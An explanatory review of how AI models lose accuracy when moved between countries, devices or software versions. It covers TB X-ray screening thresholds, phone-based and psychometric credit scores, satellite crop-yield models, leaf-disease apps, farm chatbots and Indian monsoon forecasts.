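X-ray machines also affect the software's results, and their effect can easily be mistaken for a difference between countries. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.91 in South Africa and 0.86 in Lesotho. All the South African patients were X-rayed on a Fujifilm machine that was not used for anyone in the Lesotho group, and CAD4TB needed different thresholds on different machines. The study therefore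 cannot separate the effect of the country from the effect of the equipment.

### Different results within South Africa

South Africa was the only country where CAD4TB met the target at the common threshold, but a national result may not hold for every group within a country. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, tested the same version of CAD4TB at a mobile camp in rural KwaZulu-Natal that offered free screening to local residents over 15. A threshold of 40 caught 66.7% of the confirmed cases there, while the slightly lower threshold of 36.31 had caught 93.3% among South African outpatients. That gap is wider than the range across the seven countries, and the small difference in threshold is unlikely to explain most of it.

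The outpatients had sought help for a cough, while the camp screened anyone who came. Chen and colleagues note that almost 80% of the 99 confirmed cases in the rural study had no symptoms, and that expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 as normal. In that study, the software had to detect milder disease, some of which may not have been visible on an X-ray.

The comparison of 12 products by Qin and colleagues also used people from a community survey. At roughly 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 32.5% to 67.7%, so no product met WHO's target. The sample was difficult because the survey had tested sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, which excluded the healthy people with clear lungs whom any product could easily rule out. All 12 products read the same X-rays, so the differences between them are more reliable than the absolute figures. Those differences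 were about as large as the differences between countries for CAD4TB.

### Separate thresholds by age and sex

If different populations need different thresholds, a programme might do better to set each patient's threshold by age and sex. Sung and colleagues tried this with 52,835 people they screened in and around Kampala. For each group, they looked for the score at which 2% of people would have a positive Xpert test. That score was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. TB was about four times as common in men, and older people more often had lung abnormalities from other causes.

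Despite that wide gap, separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain was small because 272 of the 382 people with a positive Xpert test had scored 0.9 or more, high enough to be flagged under any of the thresholds. Still, separate thresholds found about two more cases in every hundred without requiring extra tests. Thresholds by age alone gave no consistent gain.

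### The same threshold after an update

A software update can also make a threshold fail, even when the population, the X-ray machine and the clinic stay the same. Fehr and colleagues ran three successive versions of CAD4TB on the same X-rays from KwaZulu-Natal. The AUC only changed from 0.78 to 0.80, but the newest version gave much lower scores.

| CAD4TB version, threshold 40 | Share of cases missed | Share of participants needing a sputum test |
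|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 20.2% | 27.0% |
| Version 6 | 11.1% | 45.9% |
| Version 7 | 33.3% | 10.3% |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would miss three times as many people with tuberculosis, and laboratory staff would notice only a drop in their workload.

INSIGHT CXR changed in the other direction. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% with the old version to 23.1% with the new one, and the number of sputum tests rose by 36.4%. A new threshold brought sensitivity and specificity back to about their old levels. Resetting the threshold works well here because the update mostly shifted the scores and left their order much the same, whereas in Tanzania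 the problem was the order itself.

Programmes may not know they need to do this. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make developers disclose the changes between versions, which they say developers treat as trade secrets.

### How a programme sets its own threshold

CAD4TB version 7 has no obvious default threshold. It reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 36 in the seven-country study, but Nzimande and colleagues had to use 21 to reach the same sensitivity in South Africa and Lesotho. The manufacturer recommends 60.

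WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) is a toolkit for choosing a threshold locally. "Calibration" here means choosing that threshold, not checking probabilities against observed frequencies. A screening programme using the toolkit X-rays everyone who would be eligible for screening, runs the software and tests everyone's sputum, including that of people with clear X-rays. An online calculator then shows how many cases each possible threshold would miss, how many tests it would require and what they would cost.

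In one of the toolkit's examples, two sites that can each run ten tests a day need four months to enrol 1,600 people. The tests cost about $21,000 at an assumed $13 each, plus an ethics fee of around $1,000 and the cost of staff. Where TB is rare, the study has to be several times larger. A programme can save money by using stored X-rays and laboratory results, but clinic records mostly come from people who were ill enough to seek care, so they are a poor basis for setting a threshold for community screening. WHO also warns that a city hospital, a screening programme for miners and a rural campaign in the same country may each need their own study.

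Measuring the software's sensitivity reliably requires testing people with low scores, even though this is expensive and few of them have TB. In the Ugandan study, about 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and nobody asked them for sputum. If 0.1% of them had TB, qXR's sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 was 79.1%. If 0.3% did, it was 65.6%. The difference comes from fewer than 100 possible cases among almost 44,000 untested people. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends testing every participant in a pilot for this reason, and resetting the threshold for each new version of the software.

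Many programmes cannot afford such a study. In Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières tried a cheaper method, which Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays from earlier screening, in which radiologists had referred 224 people (35%) for a sputum test. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number. The team started at 25 to be cautious.

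The other limit was the laboratory, which could take 30 referrals a day from a truck that screened up to 87 people, again about 35%. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Almost eight months later, the team found that only seven of 473 sputum tests from people who had scored between 28 and 31 had been positive, and it raised the threshold to 32. On the data collected up to then, this change would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have missed 88.

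Over the year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. To do this, the project bought two more Xpert machines, hired two technicians, sent two staff members to the Netherlands for training, and monitored the results throughout. Staff trusted the software more as they saw the data, though one still rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 because it had cleared X-rays that looked abnormal to them.

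The Manila method avoided the manufacturer's default and kept the laboratory running, but unlike the full study, it cannot measure how much TB the programme misses. Matching the radiologists' referral rate sends the same number of people for a test, but not necessarily the right people. People below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms or somebody overrode the software. The 340 cases therefore include nobody who scored under 28, and the true share of missed cases must be higher than it appears from these figures.

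### Human readers vary too

In clinics without software, people have to read the X-rays, and their accuracy also varies from place to place. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* reports that radiologists at an Indian hospital caught 56% of confirmed cases, while qXR caught 71%. The senior radiologist in the study by Fehr and colleagues caught 80.8%. In the sample that Qin and colleagues used, the survey's doctors had flagged 93% of people with TB, but also 61% of people without it. Both of those figures are higher than the doctors' true rates, because the sample included only people who had a sputum test, and having an X-ray flagged by a doctor was one of the two ways to get one.

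The skill of the available human reader affects how good the software looks. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, six products matched an expert reader, and three did better than a less experienced one. In KwaZulu-Natal, however, all three versions of CAD4TB raised more false alarms than the radiologist when researchers matched their sensitivity to the radiologist's as closely as they could.

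Flagging more people does not necessarily find more disease. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, software in Vietnamese district clinics flagged 12.9% to 16.3% of X-rays, while doctors flagged 7.8% to 11.1%. When both had flagged an X-ray, 387 of 1,337 sputum tests were positive, compared with 10 of the other 724 tests.

Human readers also vary, which is a good reason not to reject software merely because its accuracy changes from country to country. A threshold chosen in one country may still be unsafe in another. Worodria and colleagues did not have doctors read the X-rays from the seven countries, so nobody can tell from their study whether the software varies more than doctors do, or whether a Tanzanian clinic would have missed fewer patients without it.

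## Credit scores and wealth estimates from phone data

People's phone habits depend on local prices, paydays and manners, whereas tuberculosis damages lungs in much the same way everywhere. Lenders use those habits to score applicants because many people in poorer countries have a phone but no bank account or record of past loans. The industry is young and mostly private. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026) mapped 448 firms that score borrowers from unconventional data, most often payment records. Some lenders give applicants a personality test instead.

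### From call records to a repayment score

Björkegren and Grissen (2018), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment*, studied a phone company in a middle-income South American country where only 34% of adults had bank accounts. The company was moving customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, in effect lending them the price of their calls. It screened out very few customers, so the researchers could see whether both low-risk and high-risk customers paid. Of 7,068 customers, 11% defaulted, which the company defined as being 15 days late.

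The researchers had a log of each customer's calls and texts, typically for the 16 weeks before the loan. It recorded times, durations and the nearest phone mast, but not what anyone said. They calculated measures such as texts per day or minutes spoken with each contact, then summarized each measure by its average, spread, trend and regularity. This gave about 5,500 numbers per person, which they used to fit models that predicted repayment.

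No single phone measure predicted repayment well. The best one, how regularly a person texted, had a correlation with repayment of only 0.16 in absolute value, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. But models that combined the phone measures had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76, depending on the type of model, while those using credit-bureau records reached at most 0.57.

These results weakened over time, even within one country. When the researchers trained the same types of model on earlier loans and tested them on later ones, the AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. Part of the drop came from using only half of the phone data, but the models had probably also learned patterns caused by events specific to certain weeks. Another model compared only customers who had taken loans in the same week. Its AUC was just 0.62 in the first test, but 0.64 on the later loans.

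### Swapping models between Rwanda and Afghanistan

Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, tested how well models built in one country work in another. The models used two months of phone records to predict wealth, as measured by survey questions about possessions and housing. Their accuracy is given as R², the share of the variation in wealth that the predictions account for. A model that assigned everybody the average wealth would have an R² of 0, and a perfect model would have 1.

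A model trained and tested in Rwanda had an R² of 0.33, and one trained and tested in Afghanistan with the same method did about as well. Each country needed its own model, because the Rwandan model had an R² of only 0.05 among Afghans, and the Afghan model only 0.07 among Rwandans.

The swap changed more than the country. The 856 Rwandans came from every district and answered a phone survey in 2009, when the network reached only about a tenth of the population. The 1,234 Afghans were male heads of household in two provinces, interviewed in 2015 and 2016, when about 70% of the population had mobile phones. Both groups answered the same questions about their possessions, but each possession's weight in the wealth index differed between the countries. The records also came from different phone companies, and a swap between two companies in one country might have lowered R² too.

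### What a missed call means

Blumenstock uses the missed call to explain why some of the loss may be unavoidable. In many countries, people ask for a call back by ringing and hanging up before anyone answers. The person they ring is often the richer of the two. Other countries don't have this custom.

Suppose each country has 100 richer and 100 poorer subscribers, and a model uses only the number of missed calls they receive.

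| | Country with the custom | Country without it |
|---|---|---|
| Richer people with many missed calls | 60 | 40 |
| Poorer people with many missed calls | 20 | 40 |
| All people with many missed calls | 80 | 80 |
| Share of them who are richer | 75% | 50% |

A model trained in the first country gives anyone with many missed calls a 75% chance of being richer, but in the second country that person is as likely to be poor as rich. A new threshold cannot help, because missed calls do not predict wealth there. Comparing the two countries' phone records would not reveal this relation shift, since 80 of 200 people receive many missed calls in both.

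Real models combine hundreds of measures, and some may mean the same thing in another country, which could be why the swapped models still did slightly better than guessing. Blumenstock did not measure how much missed calls contributed to the failure, but credit models can rest on similar assumptions. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that people who let their phone credit run out and depend on others to call them may be more likely to default. The same habit may indicate thrift in a country where people routinely hang up to save money.

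### Mobile money in three countries

In *Predictors without Borders*, Khan and Blumenstock worked with more closely matched data from Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia. They used ten days of call records to predict who would use mobile money, a payment service run by phone companies, over a later three-month period. They balanced the samples so guessing would be right half the time. Models trained and tested in the same country were right 71% to 78% of the time in Ghana and Zambia, but only 58% to 59% in Pakistan.

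The researchers then tested each model in the other two countries. They call the results "quite ineffective" but don't give exact percentages. Part of the explanation is that the most useful measures differed between countries. In Ghana and Pakistan, they described a person's network of contacts, while in Zambia they described the diversity of a person's activity, such as how widely their contacts were spread. But the Ghanaian model also did badly in Pakistan, so two countries can rely on the same broad type of measure and still need different models.

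Some of the Pakistani labels may also have been wrong. The study counted anyone with at least one mobile money transaction as a user. Khan and Blumenstock had heard that Pakistani shopkeepers who sell phone credit often make the transaction on the customer's behalf, so the data would show some people as users who had not chosen to be. If a model trained in Ghana correctly identified such a person as a non-user, the study would count its answer as wrong. The evidence for this practice is anecdotal, but the resulting label errors could explain some of the poor results in Pakistan, including those of the model trained there.

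### Four countries without a swap

A newer study, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), covers Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Each model was trained and tested within a single country, so the study does not test how well a model transfers to another. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.20 in Afghanistan, 0.42 in Malawi, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.59 in Togo.

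Squaring a correlation gives a rough equivalent of R², so these results range from about 0.04 to 0.35. The Afghan model, tested in the province where it was trained, had about as low an R² as the Rwandan model had among Afghans in the earlier swap. A low R² in a new country is therefore not enough to show that the move made a model less accurate.

The people in the new sample may be hard to tell apart. Aiken and colleagues had data on 528 people from rural households in one Afghan province, while the Togolese sample was much larger and represented the whole country. When they restricted the national samples from Togo and Côte d'Ivoire to rural people, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. This may explain some of the loss in the Rwanda–Afghanistan swap, but it cannot explain why an Afghan model did so much better than a Rwandan one on the same Afghans.

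The study also suggests how much survey data a local model would need, since accuracy improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people and more slowly after that. Even with local data, phone records hardly predicted income, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

### Test answers from Africa, borrowers in Peru

The best evidence that a credit score developed in one country can work in another comes from psychometric tests, which measure personality and mental ability. A company called EFL developed one in which small-business owners repeat strings of digits from memory and respond to statements such as "I am a leader in most groups."

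Lenders often report the accuracy of such scores as a Gini coefficient, which is a rescaled AUC:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1, so AUC = (1 + Gini) ÷ 2

A Gini of 0 is guessing, 20% is an AUC of 0.60, and 40% is an AUC of 0.70.

Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte (2013), in *Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru*, built a score from borrowers in Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria, without any Peruvian data, and applied it to 275 clients of a Peruvian microlender. The table shows the results for six definitions of a bad borrower. They had records from other creditors for only 254 of the clients.

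| Definition of a bad borrower | Number | AUC | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late on this loan | 35 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 60 days late on this loan | 9 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 90 days late on this loan | 7 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 30 days late with any creditor | 101 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 60 days late with any creditor | 42 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 90 days late with any creditor | 29 | 0.60 | 20% |

The study's summary gives a Gini of 20% to 40%, but the African score never exceeded 20%. The 40% comes from a different model, which the researchers built from the Peruvian clients' own answers, tested on the same people, and described as "surely over-fit".

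On the African data, the score had an AUC of 0.66. (The researchers convert this to a Gini of 36%, but their own formula gives 32%.) On the Peruvian data, it therefore lost between a third and four-fifths of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50. Even the best result in the table, an AUC of 0.60, is uncertain because the sample had only 29 bad borrowers. Its margin of error is roughly 0.11 either way, so the range includes 0.50. The result for the 101 people who were 30 days late with any creditor is more certain, and its range just excludes 0.50.

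Still, the score did better than guessing under all six definitions, and the test was hard. The Peruvian businesses were much smaller than the African ones, and the lender had already approved all the clients, probably screening out many of the obvious risks.

### Why test answers might travel better

Klinger and colleagues compare their test to using height to predict success at basketball. Average height may differ between countries, but the method works if taller people play better in each of them. A score can likewise be useful for ranking applicants within each country even when average answers differ widely between countries. The Peruvian clients remembered three digits on average and the Nigerians seven, but clients with better memories had higher sales in most of the countries studied. A cut-off chosen in Nigeria would still be of little use in Peru, much as thresholds for tuberculosis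 software need local adjustment.

Another advantage of a test is that its designers choose what everyone is asked, whereas they cannot control phone tariffs or who is expected to return a call. But the same wording can mean different things in different places, as the researchers concede about the phrase "act naturally". Of the seven personality statements they compared across countries, only "I rarely live up to my own performance standards" had a fairly consistent relationship with sales, and even that relationship did not hold in Ghana. The case for a universal test is therefore plausible but weak.

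Fine (2025), in *Psychometric Credit Scoring in Latin America*, found more encouraging results with a larger group of 26,638 borrowers in five countries. The psychometric model's AUC ranged from 0.629 to 0.767 (a Gini of 26% to 53%), and default rates fell steadily as scores rose. Fine may have an interest in the result, having listed the firm Innovative Assessments International as an affiliation in *Character Counts* (2024). The five countries are in one region, so the study is an easier test of transfer than the move from Africa to Peru.

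In ordinary credit scoring, Andreeva, Ansell and Crook's *Credit scoring in the context of European integration* found that a single model classified borrowers adequately in several European countries, although earlier studies had less favourable results.

### Imported scores in use

One of Peru's five largest banks made loans using a psychometric score that EFL had built from 920 observations, almost all of them African. The bank had no local results to guide it, so it set an arbitrary cut-off. It offered a loan to every small-business owner who scored above the cut-off, whatever their credit history.

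*Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method for Small and Medium Enterprise Lending?* (Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues, 2018) compared applicants just above the cut-off for a loan offer with those just below it. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so later differences between them were probably due to the offer. Among people without a credit history, the offer raised the share who took out a new business loan within six months by 34 to 54 percentage points. Most of these loans came from other lenders, and the bank's staff said applicants had used its approval letters to get better terms elsewhere. The researchers found no strong evidence that this group repaid less reliably.

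In the full sample, applicants just above the cut-off had credit scores 113 to 241 points lower about four years later than those just below it, who averaged 537. The difference was statistically clear only among people who already had a credit history. The score's African origin may have had nothing to do with this outcome. The bank was lending to people with known bad records, and a guarantee covered part of its losses, which may have made it less careful about collecting payments.

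Phone-based credit scores have also been transferred between countries. Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* describes how to launch one in a country with no repayment history for this kind of loan. The method uses data on phone users and borrowers in the original country, and on phone users in the new one, to estimate how future borrowers there will behave. It can adjust for differences in the mix of customers, but it assumes that people with the same phone habits repay equally well in both countries. The missed-call example shows how that assumption could fail.

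*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that Speakman's team launched such a product in one East African country using data from another. No lender or regulator appears to have published default figures for a credit score that failed in a second country. Lenders guard their models closely and have little reason to publicize a failure, so the lack of public cases is not good evidence that imported scores work.

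The documented failures of phone models are in predicting wealth and mobile money use. Neither is the same as loan default, because a rich customer may refuse to repay and a poor one may always repay on time. The fall in R² from 0.33 to 0.05 is a good reason to test a phone-based credit score before using it abroad, but a lender cannot work out from that fall how many more loans would go bad.

### Refused borrowers and unaffordable loans

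If the Peruvian microlender had refused the fifth of clients with the lowest African-built scores, it would have turned away about 51 people. About 12 of them later fell at least 60 days behind with a creditor. The other 39 did not, and they would have been the ones harmed by the weak score. Refusing 51 people at random would have turned away about eight who fell that far behind.

The harm to those 39 people would depend on what else they could borrow. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, a study of M-Shwari, a Kenyan phone-based loan, found that 68% of people who narrowly failed to qualify had given up some spending because of an unexpected expense, compared with 62% of those who narrowly qualified. The lender is unlikely to notice that it has wrongly refused someone, because a person who never receives a loan cannot show that they would have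 repaid it.

The opposite mistake is lending to somebody who cannot afford to repay. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that critics have accused Kenyan digital lenders of charging more than 100% a year and publicly shaming borrowers who fall behind. A default can also make later borrowing harder. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit*, credit bureaus had negative listings for 3.2 million Kenyans by 2020, and most of the defaults involved digital loans.

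Default rates do not measure all of the hardship borrowers face. In surveys described in CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution*, 31% of digital borrowers in Tanzania and 12% in Kenya said they had defaulted. But 20% of the Kenyan borrowers had bought less food to repay a loan, compared with 9% of the Tanzanians. A borrower who skipped meals and repaid on time would be recorded as a success in a lender's data, so even a model with a perfect AUC could approve loans that leave people worse off.

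These figures describe digital lending in general, and none links hardship to an imported score. Innovations for Poverty Action notes that rigorous studies have not found harm to the average borrower. People approved by mistake because of a faulty score could still suffer serious losses that don't show up in that average, since most borrowers repay.

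## Crop diagnosis, yield prediction and farm advice

Models that use satellite images or photographs of leaves have so far often done about as badly in new countries as models of phone habits, even though the images record physical things. Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers have gone better, partly because researchers checked global weather models against local rain records before anyone relied on them.

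### Maize yields in five African countries

Aid agencies want to forecast harvests in countries where few people measure crops. They could train a model on countries with good field records, then apply it to satellite images of the others. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) tested this on 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania.

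The simplest models used the brightness of each field in ten colour bands, measures of greenness and moisture, and rainfall. Others used 768 numbers calculated from the satellite picture by a large image model, such as Prithvi-EO, which IBM and NASA had trained on satellite images.

Adjei scored each model in two ways. A random split put fields from all five countries in both the training and test data. In the leave-one-country-out test, the model trained on four countries and predicted yields in the fifth. The table shows four of the nine combinations.

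| Inputs | Type of model | R², random split | R², unseen country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO | Linear | 0.180 | −0.027 |
| Colour bands and rainfall | Linear | 0.191 | −0.093 |
| Prithvi-EO | Decision trees | 0.300 | −0.060 |
| Colour bands and rainfall | Decision trees | 0.291 | −0.068 |

All nine had a positive R² in the random split and a negative one in unseen countries. R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, can fall below zero because of how statisticians calculate it:

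R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

A negative R² means that the model's errors were larger than they would have been if it had predicted the test data's average yield for every field. A model with a negative R² can still be useful. Rwandan fields yielded 3,993 kg per hectare on average, and those in the other four countries about 2,504 kg. Predicting 2,504 kg for every Rwandan field gives an R² of −0.63 within Rwanda. A model that explained half the variation in yield between Rwandan fields, but underestimated yields by 1,489 kg on average, would still have an R² of −0.13. It would be useless for estimating the national harvest, but it might show which districts needed help. Adjei reports R² and the size of the errors, which can't show whether the models ranked fields correctly.

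The random split also inflated the models' scores. Adjei's figures imply that differences between the five national averages account for about 27% of the variation in yield. A model that only identified the country and predicted its average yield would therefore have had an R² of about 0.27, higher than five of the nine models. Much of the fall may come from no longer being able to use these national differences, and the models may never have picked up much about the maize itself. If so, a reliable national average could improve a forecast more than a better image model would.

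Prithvi-EO's richer description of each field did not close the gap. Adjei acknowledges that the test did not suit the model, which is designed for a series of images over time but received only one, and which was trained mostly on images from North America. But some causes of high yields, such as fertiliser, seed variety and fertile soil, may not be visible in any satellite image. If two fields look the same from space but the Rwandan one yields twice as much as the Malawian one, that is relation shift, which a more detailed description of the image won't correct.

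The Nigerian data were regional statistics, not measurements of individual fields. The simpler inputs still performed poorly when Nigeria was left out, with R² between −0.14 and −0.28. The study covered only five countries, and results varied widely among them, so it can't establish which inputs were best.

### Leaf photographs

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) reported the first well-known fall in accuracy for leaf diagnosis in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. They used PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops. Their best model named both the crop and the disease correctly in 99.35% of the PlantVillage photographs held back for testing. On 121 photographs from other sources, accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

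PlantVillage photographs show a single leaf, face up, on a plain background. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) used a model trained on just eight background pixels to show that the backgrounds help reveal the diagnosis. But the 31.4% came from a model trained on leaves with the background removed, so background clues cannot explain the whole fall.

In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on PlantVillage, which they list as American, and tested it on PlantDoc, a collection of cluttered field photographs that they list as Indian. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, fell from 99.1% to 12.9%.

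Part of that fall comes from PlantDoc being harder, rather than from the move. A model trained on PlantDoc itself reached only 58.1%, so that is the fairer figure to compare with 12.9%. Training on six collections from several countries raised the result on PlantDoc to 39.6%. The researchers present this as a partial recovery, but the six collections included PlantDoc's own training photographs. The combined model did worse on PlantDoc than one trained on PlantDoc alone, though it also had more diseases to choose from.

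Other recent models have done better on the same photographs. *GreenAid* reports that one model trained on PlantVillage got 68% of PlantDoc photographs right, compared with 48% for a simpler version. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but a model's design seems to matter more than Nalwanga and colleagues conclude.

### The photograph or the country

PlantVillage and PlantDoc differ in camera, light and background as well as place, so a drop in performance between them is weak evidence of the effect of country. Large drops also occur within a single country.

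Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, compared three collections of rice photographs from Bangladesh, one taken in a studio and two in fields. Models averaged an F1 of 0.72 when tested on photographs from the same collection as their training data, and 0.44 on photographs from another collection. The second test had only two or three categories, so 0.44 is about what random guessing would score.

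Removing the background raised F1 by about 0.07, although chance could explain the gain. Varying the colours and angles of the training photographs produced a similar but more reliable gain. Neither change brought the score close to its original level.

Plant disease models can lose accuracy even when moved from one field to another. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) cites earlier work in which F1 was at least 98.2% when the training and test photographs came from the same field, and between 49.6% and 87.6% when they came from different fields. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained on some cucumber fields averaged 47.7% on others. Adding ten labelled photographs of each condition from the new fields, and giving them extra weight in training, raised this to 77.2%. The gain is large for so little local data, but someone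 still has to find ten examples of every disease.

The country itself may affect how well a system performs. *Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Early Detection and Forecasting* lists crop varieties, farming practices, climate and local populations of disease-causing organisms among the differences between regions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to photograph the same diseases in two countries with the same phones and instructions.

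### A cassava app in Tanzania

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases without an internet connection. Its makers trained it on 2,756 photographs of leaves from coastal Tanzania. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) also tested the app in Tanzania, so the results show its accuracy in real fields there but not in another country.

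On single leaves, the app recognised 59% of cases of cassava mosaic disease, 56% of green mite damage and only 21% of brown streak disease. Symptoms may appear on only some of a plant's leaves. When the researchers checked six leaves on each plant, the app recognised 93% of mosaic disease cases, 93% of mite damage and 73% of brown streak disease. They had only 15 plants with each condition.

Checking more leaves also makes a false alarm more likely for a healthy plant. The app wrongly flagged about 10% of the leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf were enough to diagnose a plant as diseased, and the errors were independent, the app would flag 47% of healthy plants after checking six leaves on each (1 − 0.9⁶). Farmers control the two viral diseases partly by removing infected plants, so a false alarm could lead them to remove a healthy one.

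The app's accuracy also depended heavily on the phone. In 2018 its accuracy on 170 test images was 54% with one phone and 30% with another. By 2020 an updated version scored 62% to 68% on five phones. As with X-ray machines, a buyer could mistake a gap between devices, like the one in 2018, for a difference between countries.

The updated Nuru app identified an average of 65% of images correctly, compared with 49% for trained agricultural advisers and 23% for trained farmers, the people it was meant to help, on the same images. In newer fieldwork in Tanzania and Zambia, Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)* that both the app and the advisers often misdiagnosed green mite damage.

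### Farm chatbots

A chatbot can give bad advice even when it correctly identifies the crop and the disease, because good advice also depends on local shops, laws and seasons. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five advisory systems in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The software recognises and translates the farmer's speech, then a language model writes an answer using farming documents and data on weather, soil and markets.

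A study of 800 farmers found high satisfaction with the chatbot and a net promoter score of about 60. This score is the share of people who would eagerly recommend a service minus the share who are unhappy with it. But farmers can be happy with wrong advice if it sounds sensible. For example, the chatbot might recommend a seed variety that no local dealer sells, a pesticide that the country has banned, or a planting date from a region with different rains. If it gives a dose per hectare and the farmer applies that amount to an acre, the crop gets about two and a half times the intended dose.

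Collis and colleagues also provide sets of questions and reference answers for testing language models on small-scale farming. Such a test can catch these mistakes if the reference answers come from people who know the district, because the right answer in Bihar may be wrong in Kenya.

Outsiders can't always test advisory chatbots independently. *AgroAskAI* (2025) reports that Farmer.Chat, another such chatbot, required users to upload their own material or join a registered team, which restricted independent evaluation. AgroAskAI's developers compared their system with ChatGPT instead. On a question about saving water in Kitui, Kenya, they criticised ChatGPT for mentioning planting pits and mulching without elaborating. More detail may help a farmer, but it doesn't show that the advice suits conditions in Kitui.

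### Monsoon forecasts in India

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. The date matters because farmers who sow after an early burst of rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows.

The forecasts used global AI weather models that had not been trained specifically to predict the monsoon's arrival. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked six of them against Indian rain-gauge records. In the main monsoon zone, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than that average, and the models that gave probabilities were overconfident.

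The monsoon arrives once a year, so the six most recent seasons provided few test cases. The researchers also ran models on 1965 to 1978, before most of the models' training data began. They chose two models, rejecting one that predicted no monsoon in some years. They also left out areas where dry spells often followed the first rains.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, then set a harder test: a forecast had to beat what farmers already knew, including that the rains had not yet come. In one region, if the monsoon has not arrived by 26 June, the historical arrival dates alone give a 9% chance that it will arrive in the following week. Excluding the dates that have already passed raises the chance to 42%.

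Beyond one week, the AI models alone failed this test. The team combined them with the updated historical probabilities, and the blend beat those probabilities up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 the monsoon reached India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the blend predicted this dry period.

Success in India does not mean that any global model will work anywhere. The models' training data covered the whole world, including India, and India has rainfall records going back to 1901. But the blend kept its skill when the team used fewer years of records, which is encouraging for countries with shorter ones.

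Accurate forecasts can also arrive too late. In seven of the 28 areas that received them, the rains had begun before the first message went out. The accuracy figures exclude forecasts sent after the rains had started.

### Lost crops and income

The studies of yield models and leaf diagnosis measured accuracy and did not follow farmers to harvest, so they provide no direct evidence of lost crops or income. A false diagnosis from Nuru could lead a farmer to destroy a healthy plant, but many farmers would have misdiagnosed the plant without the app.

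Evidence of benefit is also limited. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* quotes a farmer who prepared earlier and switched to more lucrative crops after receiving a monsoon forecast. This is one person's account, published by the university behind the project, and it can't show what the farmer would have earned without the forecast.

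Aitken and colleagues explain why even measuring the harvest may give the wrong answer about whether a forecast helped. Suppose a forecast correctly gives a 30% chance of a damaging dry spell. Ordinary seed would yield 2,000 kg in a good season and 400 kg in a dry one, while drought-tolerant seed would yield 1,600 kg and 1,200 kg. Ordinary seed has the slightly higher average, 1,520 kg against 1,480 kg, but a family with no savings might sensibly choose the drought-tolerant seed. In seven seasons out of ten, a researcher would then find that the family harvested 400 kg less because it acted on the forecast.

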